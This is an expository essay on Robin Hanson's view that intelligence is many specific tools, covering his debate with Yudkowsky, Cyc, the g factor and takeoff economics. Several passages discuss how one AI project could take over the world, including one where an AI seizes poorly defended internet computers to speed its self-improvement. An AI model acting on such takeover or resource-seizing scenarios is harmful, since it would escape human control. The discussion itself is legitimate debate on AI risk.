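# Robin Hanson's view of intelligence as many specific tools rather than one general faculty

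## What Hanson claims, and the debate in which he claimed it

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks intelligence is a large collection of specific skills and pieces of knowledge rather than a single faculty. In his view, a mind, human or artificial, gets better mainly by adding to this collection, and deep insights into thinking in general play a small part. He developed this view in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, over whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world.

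Hanson had worked in AI himself. George Mason University's page *Robin D. Hanson* lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and he drew on that experience in 2014 when he wrote that he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". Those nine years ended around 1994, so his experience was with an older kind of AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make very powerful AI safe. He expected a small team with a few deep insights to build a program that could improve its own design and so get better at improving it further, a process called recursive self-improvement.

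### The debate

The two men shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and traded their first posts on the subject there in June 2008. The main exchange followed in November and December. Hanson opened it with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to perfect a set of tools that help to improve one another, and to keep the gains to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to make an investor believe in such a plan. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team built tools for building better tools, but it displaced nobody and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

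Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was roughly that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would soon control a larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson opposed it. The audience favoured the motion 45 to 40 beforehand and rejected it 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson put little weight on the win, since contrarians usually win such debates. He restated his position in a post a few days later and again in February 2013. That year Yudkowsky's institute published the posts and the Jane Street transcript as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson restated his position again in 2014 after reading *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complaining on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom had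 assumed a sudden takeoff without arguing for one.

"Foom" was the debaters' nickname for that event. This report calls it a local takeoff, in which one AI project starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and within weeks becomes powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson's 2014 version adds that the machine starts out so weak that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat it. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Hanson disputed that the takeoff would be local, while most critics, according to Yudkowsky, objected to its speed.

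### Content, architecture and three separate claims

In a post called "Wrapping Up" on 7 December 2008, Hanson used the terms "content" and "architecture" to describe what he thought was the sticking point in the debate. A system's content is "its small modular features", and its architecture is "its most important, least modular features". A feature is modular if someone can add or swap it without disturbing much else. For example, a person's knowledge of the way to the station and knack for mental arithmetic are content, while the way their memory stores and retrieves information is architecture.

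Hanson used "content" to mean anything inside the architecture "that helps you focus attention well", including a baby's inborn leaning towards some patterns over others. He corrected readers, who tended to take the word to mean facts. At Jane Street he added routines and strategies, and told Yudkowsky that if a million little pieces make a head powerful, he would call most of them content even where Yudkowsky might call them architecture. This makes the statement that minds are mostly content partly true by definition. The factual question is how much of a mind is made of little pieces.

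Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is "mostly about architecture", and that it lies in being able to learn many things rather than in knowing many things. An architectural insight is a discovery about how to structure thinking that helps with most tasks at once. His example was the Bayes net, a diagram of which events make which others more or less likely, which lets a program reason from evidence to causes.

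Hanson's fullest statement of his own side is the 2014 post on Overcoming Bias. There he defined intelligence as an ability to do mental tasks, "averaged over many tasks". Both brains and computers do such tasks, he wrote, by combining modules, parts that each do a specific job. And because "intelligence" is only the name for being better at many tasks by using many good modules, "there's no one place to improve it". That last step runs together three claims that are worth pulling apart:

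- The claim about the word: "intelligence" names an average over many mental abilities, not a single quantity that causes them.
- The claim about composition: a capable mind consists mostly of content and many modules, with general architecture a minor part.
- The claim about improvement: minds get better through many small gains from many sources, rarely through large general ones.

An office program might have a thousand modules, one for each task, with its "intelligence" defined as its average score. If two copies run on computers of different speeds, and the faster copy does better at everything, speed alone explains the difference between them. The claim about the word "intelligence" then fails, though the program is still made of separate modules. If the copies instead run on identical computers, and their modules vary in quality for unrelated reasons, the score is again only an average.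 But if a programmer then finds a better general method of writing modules and rewrites all thousand with it, the claim about improvement fails while the other two still hold. A different program might be nearly all one general search routine, with hardly any stored knowledge, that engineers have improved over decades through hundreds of small speed-ups. It would improve just as Hanson expects, even though it has the composition he denies.

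So evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others. Hanson supports the first by arguing that the g factor (the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others) would appear even if modules varied independently, but this does not establish what a mind is made of. Yudkowsky made a related distinction in December 2008, after Hanson remarked that some systems are just "a mass of details", which one masters only by mastering the details. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in reasonable time.

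Hanson relies mostly on economics for the claim about improvement. In the 2011 restatement, he cited research on innovation and read it as showing that most value comes from many small innovations and that innovations with wider scope are rarer. AI Impacts' interview summary, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, records a later version of the same idea, that intelligence comes from having many "not-fully-general tools" and that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones. His argument for the claim about composition started with the career of one AI researcher.

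### Eurisko and Cyc

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought Douglas Lenat's Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for finding promising things to try. Some of these heuristics proposed new ones and could operate on any rule in the system, including themselves. For instance, Eurisko derived "investigate cases close to extremes" from the rule "investigate extreme cases". Lenat used it to design computer chips and fleets for Traveller, a spaceship war game, in which it became champion without having played a human before. But its improvements to itself eventually stopped producing enough further improvements to keep it going, even with Lenat pruning the rules by hand.

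Yudkowsky and Lenat drew opposite lessons from this. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat decided that it had too little knowledge. A learner uses what it already knows to make sense of new things, so a program that starts with almost no knowledge learns slowly however clever its rules are. So in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand as statements in a logical language, until the system knew enough to ask its own questions, read, and learn for itself. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that content was the bottleneck to achieving AI, and that they had changed Cyc's code only when new content required it.

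Yudkowsky wrote in November 2008 that Lenat had since been "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias on 1 December with "I Heart Cyc". He found Lenat's lesson about the importance of knowledge reasonable, and argued that anyone who rated Eurisko so highly should take seriously what its maker had learned from it. He added that if architecture is overrated, a takeoff that depends on architecture is less plausible. This argument is thin because it rests on one program and its author's opinion of why it stalled, and the stall fits Yudkowsky's diagnosis just as well. But Hanson also made a checkable prediction. If knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, he would expect serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats, because no other source came close in size, scope and integration.

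Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost nothing to import. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string of characters and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play exactly as before. Cyc could perhaps still count and check simple axioms for consistency, but the rest was "fake knowledge", words that had meaning only for the people who typed them. Cyc also had no way to weigh probabilities, make decisions, sense or act. He added that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's cognitive architecture is hugely more sophisticated than Cyc's.

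Hanson answered that conversation is a kind of action, and that replacing every word a person speaks or hears with a random string would ruin that person's ability to converse too. He added that computers already do many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do, so researchers should begin with whichever weak ability is most likely to lead to stronger ones. On whether answering encyclopedia questions is that ability, he said, "Surely we just don't know, right?"

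Hanson's point about conversation is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's objection. A person with scrambled words could still cook dinner and find the way home, and Hanson granted that being able to act in other ways greatly expands what one knows. He also defined content broadly enough to include skills, routines and habits of attention, but Cyc held very little of that. Yudkowsky's objection counts heavily against typed sentences as a route to AI, but much less against the idea that a mind is mostly content of some kind.

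Cyc never became widely successful. Lenat (1995) reported that the project was nearing the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high". Hanson was defending Cyc on a mailing list well before the debate. He answered one sceptic with an article about a 1998 Pentagon trial in which Cyc outscored a dozen rival systems combined, though that was the company's own account (Hanson, 2001). MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described later commercial work, in which a firm called Lucid was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, which first required adding new medical knowledge to it.

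When Lenat died on 31 August 2023, he was hoping to combine Cyc with language models. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but admitted that he had never managed to use it. The blogger Yuxi Liu gives the harshest assessment in *Cyc*, finding no evidence of general intelligence after forty years, about 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, still want something like Cyc, a broad shared store of knowledge for AI systems to draw on.

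In 2011, when Cyc was still learning slowly, Hanson suggested that it might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format. Either could be true, but Hanson didn't say how much content would be enough, so he could always say that Cyc needed more. His expectation about imports fared poorly. So did a forecast of his that a reader quoted to him under the 2008 post. He had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use "random human writings", but language models learned from ordinary text without Cyc.

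### The city with no theory

In February 2010 Hanson argued for the same conclusion in a different way, in a post mockingly titled "Is the City-ularity Near?" The land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, more than a quarter of the value of all land in the developed world by his rough figures. New York's land is valuable mainly because of how the city is organised, since people pay to be near others they expect to deal with. Yet planners laid out much of the city for horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well.

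Hanson compared minds to cities. He imagined that some geniuses discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a far better one, which people flock to. Each improvement makes the next more worthwhile, the profits pay for better theory, and the geniuses eventually own a war machine and rule everyone. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because nobody believes one brilliant idea could yield such a theory. A city works well mostly because people have succeeded in "getting lots of details right". Planners starting over on empty land must know in advance which of a thousand changes are good ideas, while those altering an existing city must fit each change to everything around it. Hanson argued that minds are also full of parts that depend intricately on one another, so they too improve best gradually.

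The story illustrates Hanson's view vividly, but it assumes that minds are like cities. People stay in New York partly because others do, which is why Hanson could predict at Jane Street that few would move to a better-planned city in the desert. A program's modules can be moved without their consent, and a better program, unlike a city, can be copied at almost no cost once someone has built it. Despite these differences, Hanson is still right that a designer rarely knows enough to replace everything at once in a system with many interlocking parts. That is a reason to expect gradual progress, but it doesn't show that no general theory of minds exists.

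### What Hanson does not deny

In 2014 Hanson called it plausible that machines would eventually be better than people at "pretty much all" mental tasks, though he thought software might need centuries to rival human abilities. Any of the three claims could hold even if AI arrives quickly. In "Wrapping Up" he read the historical record as a reason to watch for a transition some time in the next century, lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than it does now.

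He also conceded some of Yudkowsky's premises. He agreed that evolution is a poor designer, so the architecture of minds could probably be improved substantially, but he denied that this was evidence of how much architecture matters compared with content, or of how quickly anyone could find many such improvements. In 2013 he granted that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be something new. He told the Jane Street audience that he thought there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right, and that somebody should be working on it.

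## Whether "general intelligence" names one thing

### The betterness analogy

On 21 June 2011, eight days before the Jane Street debate, Hanson published a short parody called "The Betterness Explosion". He imagined someone discovering the basics of a general theory of betterness. They could use it to improve their health, work habits and business, as well as the theory itself, and after a few rounds of improvement they might rule the world. Hanson expected readers to find this silly. He then pointed out that people who worry about an "intelligence explosion" tell nearly the same story, with "intelligence" in place of "betterness".

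People call a cup of tea, a car or a government "better" for quite different reasons, so nobody expects one theory to improve them all, and anyone who wants better tea has to learn about tea. Hanson argues that "intelligence" is similarly broad because it covers every kind of mental task, so nobody should expect a powerful general theory of it either. When a commenter pressed him, he allowed that theories of betterness can exist, but thought them "unlikely to add great power".

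The commenter replied that the comparison fails because no single mechanism could make both tea and cars better, while it is reasonable to think that one mechanism supports many kinds of intelligent behaviour and that improving it would improve them all. Yudkowsky made a similar point at Jane Street. In the transcript he and Hanson published, Hanson says that New York's betterness is "just in thousands of little things", and Yudkowsky answers that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

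The commenter is right that the two cases differ. Tea and cars have little in common except that people want them to be good. Mental tasks all involve taking in information and working something out from it, and a person uses the same brain for all of them. The analogy shows that a broad word is no evidence of a single thing behind it, but there may still be one. Physical fitness is a useful comparison because it is an average over many abilities, yet a few parts of the body matter to most of them. Readers of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, argued over whether people have a "sports quotient", and one pointed out that somebody with a bad leg will do worse at almost every sport.

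In 2008 Hanson also questioned whether a single "smarts" parameter could summarise AIs with very different abilities. If one program excels at chess and another at translation, which is smarter depends on how much weight each skill is given. Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, later asked him where the case for a sudden takeoff was weakest. Hanson answered that any ordinary corporation is already "a superintelligence of sorts", since it can do far more than any one person, and that it improves itself, but slowly. Calling a corporation a superintelligence is fair if intelligence just means being able to do many mental tasks. But most of a corporation's thinking is done by human brains, which nobody can redesign, so its slow progress is weak evidence about a program that engineers can change at will.

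### Irreducible detail

Hanson argued more directly in his 2014 post *Irreducible Detail* that theory won't one day predict everything, even though people keep finding new theories. He said some of our best theories explain why. Thermodynamics implies that it is very hard to learn the exact state of a physical system. Finance theory implies that very few people can predict the returns of particular assets, since the ability would be worth a fortune. There are so many possible codes, and so many ways to attack them, that no general method is likely to break them all, so code breakers have to know a lot of specific things. Economists expect the details of future innovations to be just as hard to predict, and ecologists think the same about the details of particular ecosystems.

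Hanson then added intelligence to the list. He wrote that general theories can explain what intelligence is, but that brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules and use many of them for each task. None of these modules is fully general. They wouldn't work well in every possible universe, but they often do in ours. If most of the value comes from accumulating expensive parts like these, there may be no powerful general theory left to discover. He called this the main reason for his scepticism about a local takeoff.

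For the other items on the list, there is some reason why the detail is hard to capture in a general theory. For example, traders compete away easy predictions, and people who design codes choose ones that are hard to break. For intelligence, Hanson gave only his interpretation of how brains and software work, which is what he and Yudkowsky already disagreed about.

Predicting details is also different from acquiring them. Biologists can't use the theory of natural selection to work out which species live in a particular forest, but natural selection produced all of those species. Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that a "single, simple algorithm", evolution, had designed the human brain. It took billions of years, which fits Hanson's view. Still, even if the world is full of irreducible detail, a simple general process can accumulate that detail, and a lot then depends on how fast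 the process can run.

### The g factor

Yudkowsky cited the g factor as a sign that human intelligence has something general in it. Psychologists calculate g as the single dimension that accounts for the most variation in people's test scores. Yudkowsky called it "pretty weak evidence", but he thought that researchers who believed in g were making better predictions than those who believed in multiple intelligences. When Hanson said that employees are useful because they have learned a particular job, Yudkowsky guessed that their firm would fall in the rankings if it tried to teach the same jobs to people with IQs thirty points lower.

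Hanson replied that a correlation among people doesn't mean there is some abstract thing that an engineer could build into a machine. In 2014 he also argued that g would appear even if the mind consisted of independent modules, since most mental tasks use many of them.

An invented example shows when many separate modules can produce a large general factor. Suppose a mind has N modules, and the quality of each varies independently across people, with the same variance. Each task uses k modules drawn at random, and a person's score is the sum of their quality. Any two tasks then share k²/N modules on average, so their scores correlate at roughly k/N. With 1,000 modules and 300 per task, two tasks share about 90 modules and correlate at about 0.3. In a set of ten such tests, the first factor has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 out of a total of 10, or 37%. With only 10 modules per task, two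 tasks usually share none. The correlation drops to 0.01, and the first factor accounts for about 11% of the variance, barely more than the 10% it would account for if the tests were unrelated.

Hanson is right that a common factor can appear without a common cause, but only if each module serves a large share of all tasks. In real sets of tests, the first factor often accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. To match that with ten tests, each test would have to use between 33% and 44% of all the modules. A module that helps with a third of all mental tasks is already fairly general. But improving one module would achieve little, because each task depends on hundreds of others.

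But we can't distinguish the mind with a thousand modules from a very different one from the correlations alone. Suppose each task uses only ten modules, three that every task shares and seven of its own. Any two tasks again correlate at 0.3, but now an engineer who greatly improved the three shared modules would improve performance on every task.

Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general factor lies behind the correlations between scores on different mental tests. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice to generate artificial test scores with no general factor behind them, and they showed the pattern that Spearman had taken as evidence for one. In Thomson's sampling theory, each test draws on a sample of the mind's many small elements, or "bonds", and tests correlate because their samples overlap. Hanson explains the correlations in essentially the same way. David Bartholomew, Ian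 Deary and Martin Lawn revived the theory in *Psychological Review* in 2009, and argued that the correlations can't be used to decide between Thomson's model and Spearman's.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some treat g as a single real property of the brain. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and then help one another grow. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found some support for it in 2017, in a study that followed adolescents and young adults. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, is closer to Thomson's. In this theory, tests draw on many processes, but most tests need a few executive ones, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, which act as bottlenecks.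 That makes g only a summary of overlapping processes, which fits Hanson's view, but improving the executive ones should still help with many tasks.

In 2011 Hanson had suggested some other explanations:

- Assortative mating: people who are smart in one way tend to have children with people who are smart in other ways, so separate abilities end up in the same families. This wouldn't provide any single lever for improvement, because the abilities could still have entirely separate causes.
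- Complementary abilities: being good at one task helps with another, much as in mutualism. Improving one ability would then help others, but only as far as the links between them reach.
- A shared brain resource: some people have more of something in their brain chemistry that every task uses. This would be a single lever, since increasing the resource would improve everything at once.

Hanson could accept the last of these without changing his view much. The nearest equivalent in a computer is probably faster hardware. Every competing team has access to the advantages of silicon, so he didn't count them as architectural insights.

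More basically, g can't settle much here because it measures differences between people, so a feature that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to it. Yudkowsky himself argued that healthy people all have the same complex mental machinery, because evolution can't maintain a machine that needs ten genes if only half the population carries each one. Hardly anyone would have the whole set. If everyone has the same architecture, differences in IQ reveal very little about how much that architecture matters. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* adds that g only records a correlation among human abilities and doesn't make humans good at everything. A commenter on the post noted that AIs need not show the same correlation, though a common factor does appear in the benchmark scores of recent models.

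### Humans and chimpanzees

Comparing minds with different designs is a better way to find out how much architecture matters, and Yudkowsky's main example was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. By his account, the two lines split about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to build much new machinery, and their brains have almost exactly the same areas. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't compete with one human. There is also no branch of science in which chimpanzees outperform humans by having mostly the same architecture and more relevant content.

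Yudkowsky inferred that a fairly small difference in brain design had an enormous effect. He later added an evolutionary argument, which *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* summarises. Brains kept growing in the human line, so larger brains were probably bringing increasing returns, presumably because their wiring was improving. At Jane Street, he also asked why, if intelligence were many separate things, there weren't twenty species each good at a different one.

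Hanson thought the key human advantage was culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned more precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for it. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, so a modest difference between two species could become a huge one once the first of them crossed that threshold. Hanson granted that something in humans had changed to make this possible, but he asked how many more such changes there were. He thought a local takeoff would need a whole series of them, while Yudkowsky thought it might need only one or two.

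Hanson was less convincing when he suggested that chimpanzees could do many jobs in human society if they were willing to take orders. He noted that people have domesticated only a small fraction of animal species. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson answered that many laboratory jobs don't require much intelligence, which is true but doesn't explain why no chimpanzee could do the others.

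Under both explanations, humans with a culture would outcompete apes without one, so evidence has to come from less ordinary cases, such as an ape that grows up among humans. Yudkowsky mentioned Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up what researchers were trying to teach his mother. He learned a surprising amount but never learned to do science. So exposure to human culture isn't enough, and an ape's brain must lack something. Hanson could still say that it lacks a specific talent for learning from others, rather than a better way of thinking in general.

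Testing skills separately can help to decide between those possibilities. In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at social ones, such as copying a solution or following a cue. This favours Hanson. If humans had a generally better design, the children should have been ahead on most of the tests. Some of the advantage may appear only later in childhood, but by then culture has had years to add to it, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

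Another test is whether human power grew mainly when brains changed, which would favour Yudkowsky, or while they stayed the same, which would favour Hanson. People with brains about as large as ours lived for more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so most of the growth in human power came long after brains had grown. But Yudkowsky can reply that the earlier change in brain design made all the later growth possible. The human case is also only one example, and it can't show whether another change of that size is available.

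### One learner behind many skills

The most damaging objection to Hanson's view is that even if an adult mind consists of many specific skills, one general ability may have produced them. Yudkowsky argued at Jane Street that Hanson had to show not only that minds need content, but also that there is "no master trick to learning or producing content". He thought there was one, namely learning itself, or Bayesian updating, which means revising beliefs in proportion to the evidence. He compared it to science, where chemists and biologists developed different specialised skills but both relied on experiments. Hanson replied that science required enough people communicating with one another, not a change to the brain.

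*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, another post on LessWrong, makes the biological case for a general learner. It argues that the brain learns nearly all of its modules for jobs such as recognising faces or choosing a mate, whereas a rival theory holds that evolution made them inborn. In this account, a baby starts with a learning and reward system, a rough layout and a small set of simple circuits, and experience fills in the rest.

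Some of the evidence for a general learner comes from brains with unusual inputs. In 2000, researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from their eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed features typical of the visual cortex and let the animals see, though not as well as usual. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in areas that normally handle vision. But the same areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, as we would expect if the brain had inborn modules. A general learner could produce that pattern too, if everyone's eyes and ears connect to the same places.

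Yudkowsky's argument from the size of the genome supports the same conclusion. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, he said, and at least 90% of it is probably junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes to describe the whole body, so genes can't specify much of what an adult knows. They can still give the brain useful biases and a good starting layout.

Hanson can accept a lot of this. Learned skills are content by his definition, so a brain that learns most of its modules still fits his claim about what minds are made of. His claim about how minds improve is harder to defend, because a better way of learning could improve every skill acquired through it. Wei Dai, commenting on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, pointed out that humans can specialise in hundreds of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution has produced a specialised intelligence for any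 of them. That is hard to explain unless people have a fairly general ability to acquire skills.

In his 2014 post about Bostrom's book, Hanson answered that learning in general offers little for a project to specialise in. He thought a better learner would need improvements in "hundreds of specific kinds of learning", too many for a small team to make. Yudkowsky had already conceded that full Bayesian updating takes too much computation, so any real learner has to approximate it, and that the shortcuts that work for recognising objects may be useless for learning to negotiate. Another commenter on the 2014 post proposed something in between, a "skill acquisition module" that builds specialised modules but struggles with subjects that don't fit the ways of thinking it started with.

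But Hanson didn't say what the hundreds of kinds of learning were, or give evidence that each has to improve separately. The rewired ferrets are some evidence against his view, because tissue that normally handles sound also learned to handle sight. However, both are senses, and neither is much like planning a business. A more direct test would be to change one general part of a learner, keep its experience and computing power the same, and count how many unrelated skills it then learns faster. Researchers can do this with a program, though not with a human brain.

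## Why many tools would rule out a local takeoff

Even if minds consist of many tools, one AI project might still build those tools faster than anyone else. To rule that out, Hanson needs some economics as well. He never numbered the steps of his argument, but they go roughly like this:

1. A system needs thousands of good modules to perform well across a wide range of tasks.
2. Getting much better at nearly everything, including innovation, means improving most of those modules.
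3. Most of the improvements are small, and they come from many different people and firms.
4. Those people and firms sell their improvements, copy one another and build to shared standards, so the gains spread.
5. A project with a tiny share of the world's resources therefore can't improve faster than the rest of the world combined, and can't overtake it.

Step 1 is the claim about composition. Steps 2 and 3 depend on the claim about improvement, and they fail if a better way of learning can raise every skill at once. Step 4 is purely economic and could hold even if a single idea improved everything. The shipping container, for example, was a very powerful single idea, and Malcom McLean, whose first container ship sailed in 1956, made a fortune from it. But by the early 1970s rival lines were running container ships too, and his company didn't take over world trade.

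A local takeoff therefore requires one project to find gains that outweigh everyone else's and to keep them secret long enough to use them. For a takeoff that lasts four weeks, keeping the secret for six months would be enough.

In November 2008 Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. For example, leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, while "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices, widens it. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form, but that farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood this factor, and much of the debate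 that followed was about it.

### UberTool and Engelbart

UberTool, Hanson's imaginary firm, relied on its tools to keep improving one another. Hanson thought such feedback loops were common but usually ran out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had made a large and lasting change to the growth rate of the world economy.

Douglas Engelbart seemed to have everything such a plan needs. In a 1962 paper, he explained how computers could help people think and foresaw in some detail what the tools would look like. His team then worked on them for years. Hanson doubted that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, since it couldn't have given him all the small insights.

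Yudkowsky's explanation was instead that Engelbart's tools never changed the brains using them. A text editor saves the effort of fighting a typewriter, but the ideas still come from the same brain. If fighting the typewriter was only a tenth as much of the work of writing as Engelbart thought, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. The team also got most of its technology from outside. If it created only 1% of the progress it used, making its own work 50% more productive would speed up its overall progress by half a percent. In his published exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared Engelbart to an investor whose bonds pay so little interest that he can't buy many more.

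Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern office workers were only 10% more productive than those of 1950. He also asked why only changes to mental architecture should be called "recursive", when many innovations widen the range of things that people can improve. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" in a similarly broad way, including cases where humans still do almost all the work.

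Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a head start in useful tools isn't enough to overtake the world, but weaker evidence about a project whose tools can do the thinking. However, Yudkowsky's own arithmetic would also apply to an AI project that depends on the rest of the world for most of its chips, software and ideas. Such a project couldn't pull far ahead until its AI was producing most of these itself.

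### How large the lead would have to be

Hanson made this argument in his 2014 reply to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom described a project that passes a "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and then reaches the combined intellectual ability of humanity. Hanson noticed that Bostrom's graph showed humanity's ability as a flat line, as if nobody else improved anything in the meantime. He asked what would give one small project such an advantage when everyone else is also innovating as well as they can. Secrecy would stop rivals from building on the project's gains, but it would also cost the project the revenue it needs to grow.

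Bostrom drew comparisons with nuclear weapons and rockets, which different countries built years apart. Hanson thought that improving thousands of modules would take far more innovation than projects of that size could produce. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. This person might picture industry as an object that a blacksmith could forge and wave about in the town square until everybody bowed.

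Suppose, for illustration, that the project starts with a millionth of the world's capacity and matches the rest of the world in four weeks. It would have to double about twenty times, or once every 1.4 days. Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy at 15 years, so the project would be doubling about 3,900 times as fast. Small things such as new companies and viruses often grow much faster than the world economy, but it would be extraordinary for the project to keep up that pace until it was as large as everything else put together.

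In "Wrapping Up", Hanson did a similar calculation for insights. He imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubles the system's effectiveness and so gives it just enough power to find the next. Together they multiply its effectiveness by about a million, which Hanson called "nowhere near enough". His conclusion seems too strong, because a million is exactly what the project in the example above would need to catch up. In 2008 the world economy produced a little over $60 trillion a year. A team spending $6 million a year had about a ten-millionth of that, so a million-fold gain would bring it to about a tenth. Hanson could fairly reply that a system doesn't come to own twice as many factories just by thinking twice as well.

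How quickly the insights arrive matters as much as their number. Suppose the first takes a year and all of them are equally hard to find. Since each one doubles the system's speed, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and all twenty take less than two years. The last fifteen arrive within about 23 days. But if each insight is twice as hard to find as the one before, each takes a year, and all twenty take twenty years. A takeoff lasting weeks requires the system to improve faster than the remaining problems get harder.

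A project could also grow by stealing. Yudkowsky described an AI that has planned fifty years' worth of improvements to itself and then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, those improvements would take five years instead of fifty. Hanson's later descriptions of a takeoff include theft, and he noted that the rest of the world would be working to protect itself. But a project that was much better than the world at breaking into computers might gain a lot of resources without being better at most mental tasks, and the first two steps of Hanson's argument don't rule that out.

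### Hanson's five reasons for expecting few deep insights

Hanson argued on a mailing list in 1998 that if half a dozen big insights explained most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page. Anyone who understood that page would then be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else, which was plainly false. This is a reasonable argument about the insights people had at the time, but it doesn't rule out better ones that nobody had found yet.

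In *Debating Yudkowsky*, which he wrote just after the Jane Street debate in 2011, Hanson gave five reasons to think that powerful architectural insights are rare:

- In the research on innovation that he relied on, innovations with a wide scope are rare and usually need many small ones to support them, and "intelligence" has an extremely wide scope.
- Whatever first set humans apart didn't immediately let them support a larger population. It only made their ability to do so grow faster, as farming and industry did later. Hanson inferred that any improvement in brain architecture mainly helped innovations to spread.
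- Older AI researchers commonly say that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones.
- Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of content.
- Most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. Recent ones, such as IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, came from combining many small contributions.

Hanson's appeal to what older researchers say is probably his weakest argument. Even if every new architecture rearranges old ideas, a rearrangement can have large effects. By Hanson's own account, a modest change to a primate brain let humans accumulate culture and take over the planet. And if, as he argues, old methods succeed only once computers are fast enough, researchers who worked on slow computers couldn't tell which architectures would eventually matter.

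The research on innovation is better evidence because it covers many industries and doesn't depend on anyone's impression of AI. But it describes innovation by people, whose abilities hardly changed while they worked.

By 2016 the list had grown to fifteen items, in a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. The additions include the claims that a few geniuses don't account for most research progress and that intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other work. A reader complained that Hanson's assertions were much stronger than the studies he cited for them, and Muehlhauser agreed.

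### Yudkowsky's feedback equations

Yudkowsky thought that evidence from human innovation was misleading because it left out a feedback loop. Let y be the total progress so far. While the researchers' abilities stay the same, y depends on how long they have been working, so y = f(t). If a system improves itself, its rate of progress depends on y, so dy/dt = f(y). For example, someone who spends the interest on a bond receives the same amount each year, so y = At, while someone who reinvests it earns compound interest, so dy/dt = Ay and y grows exponentially.

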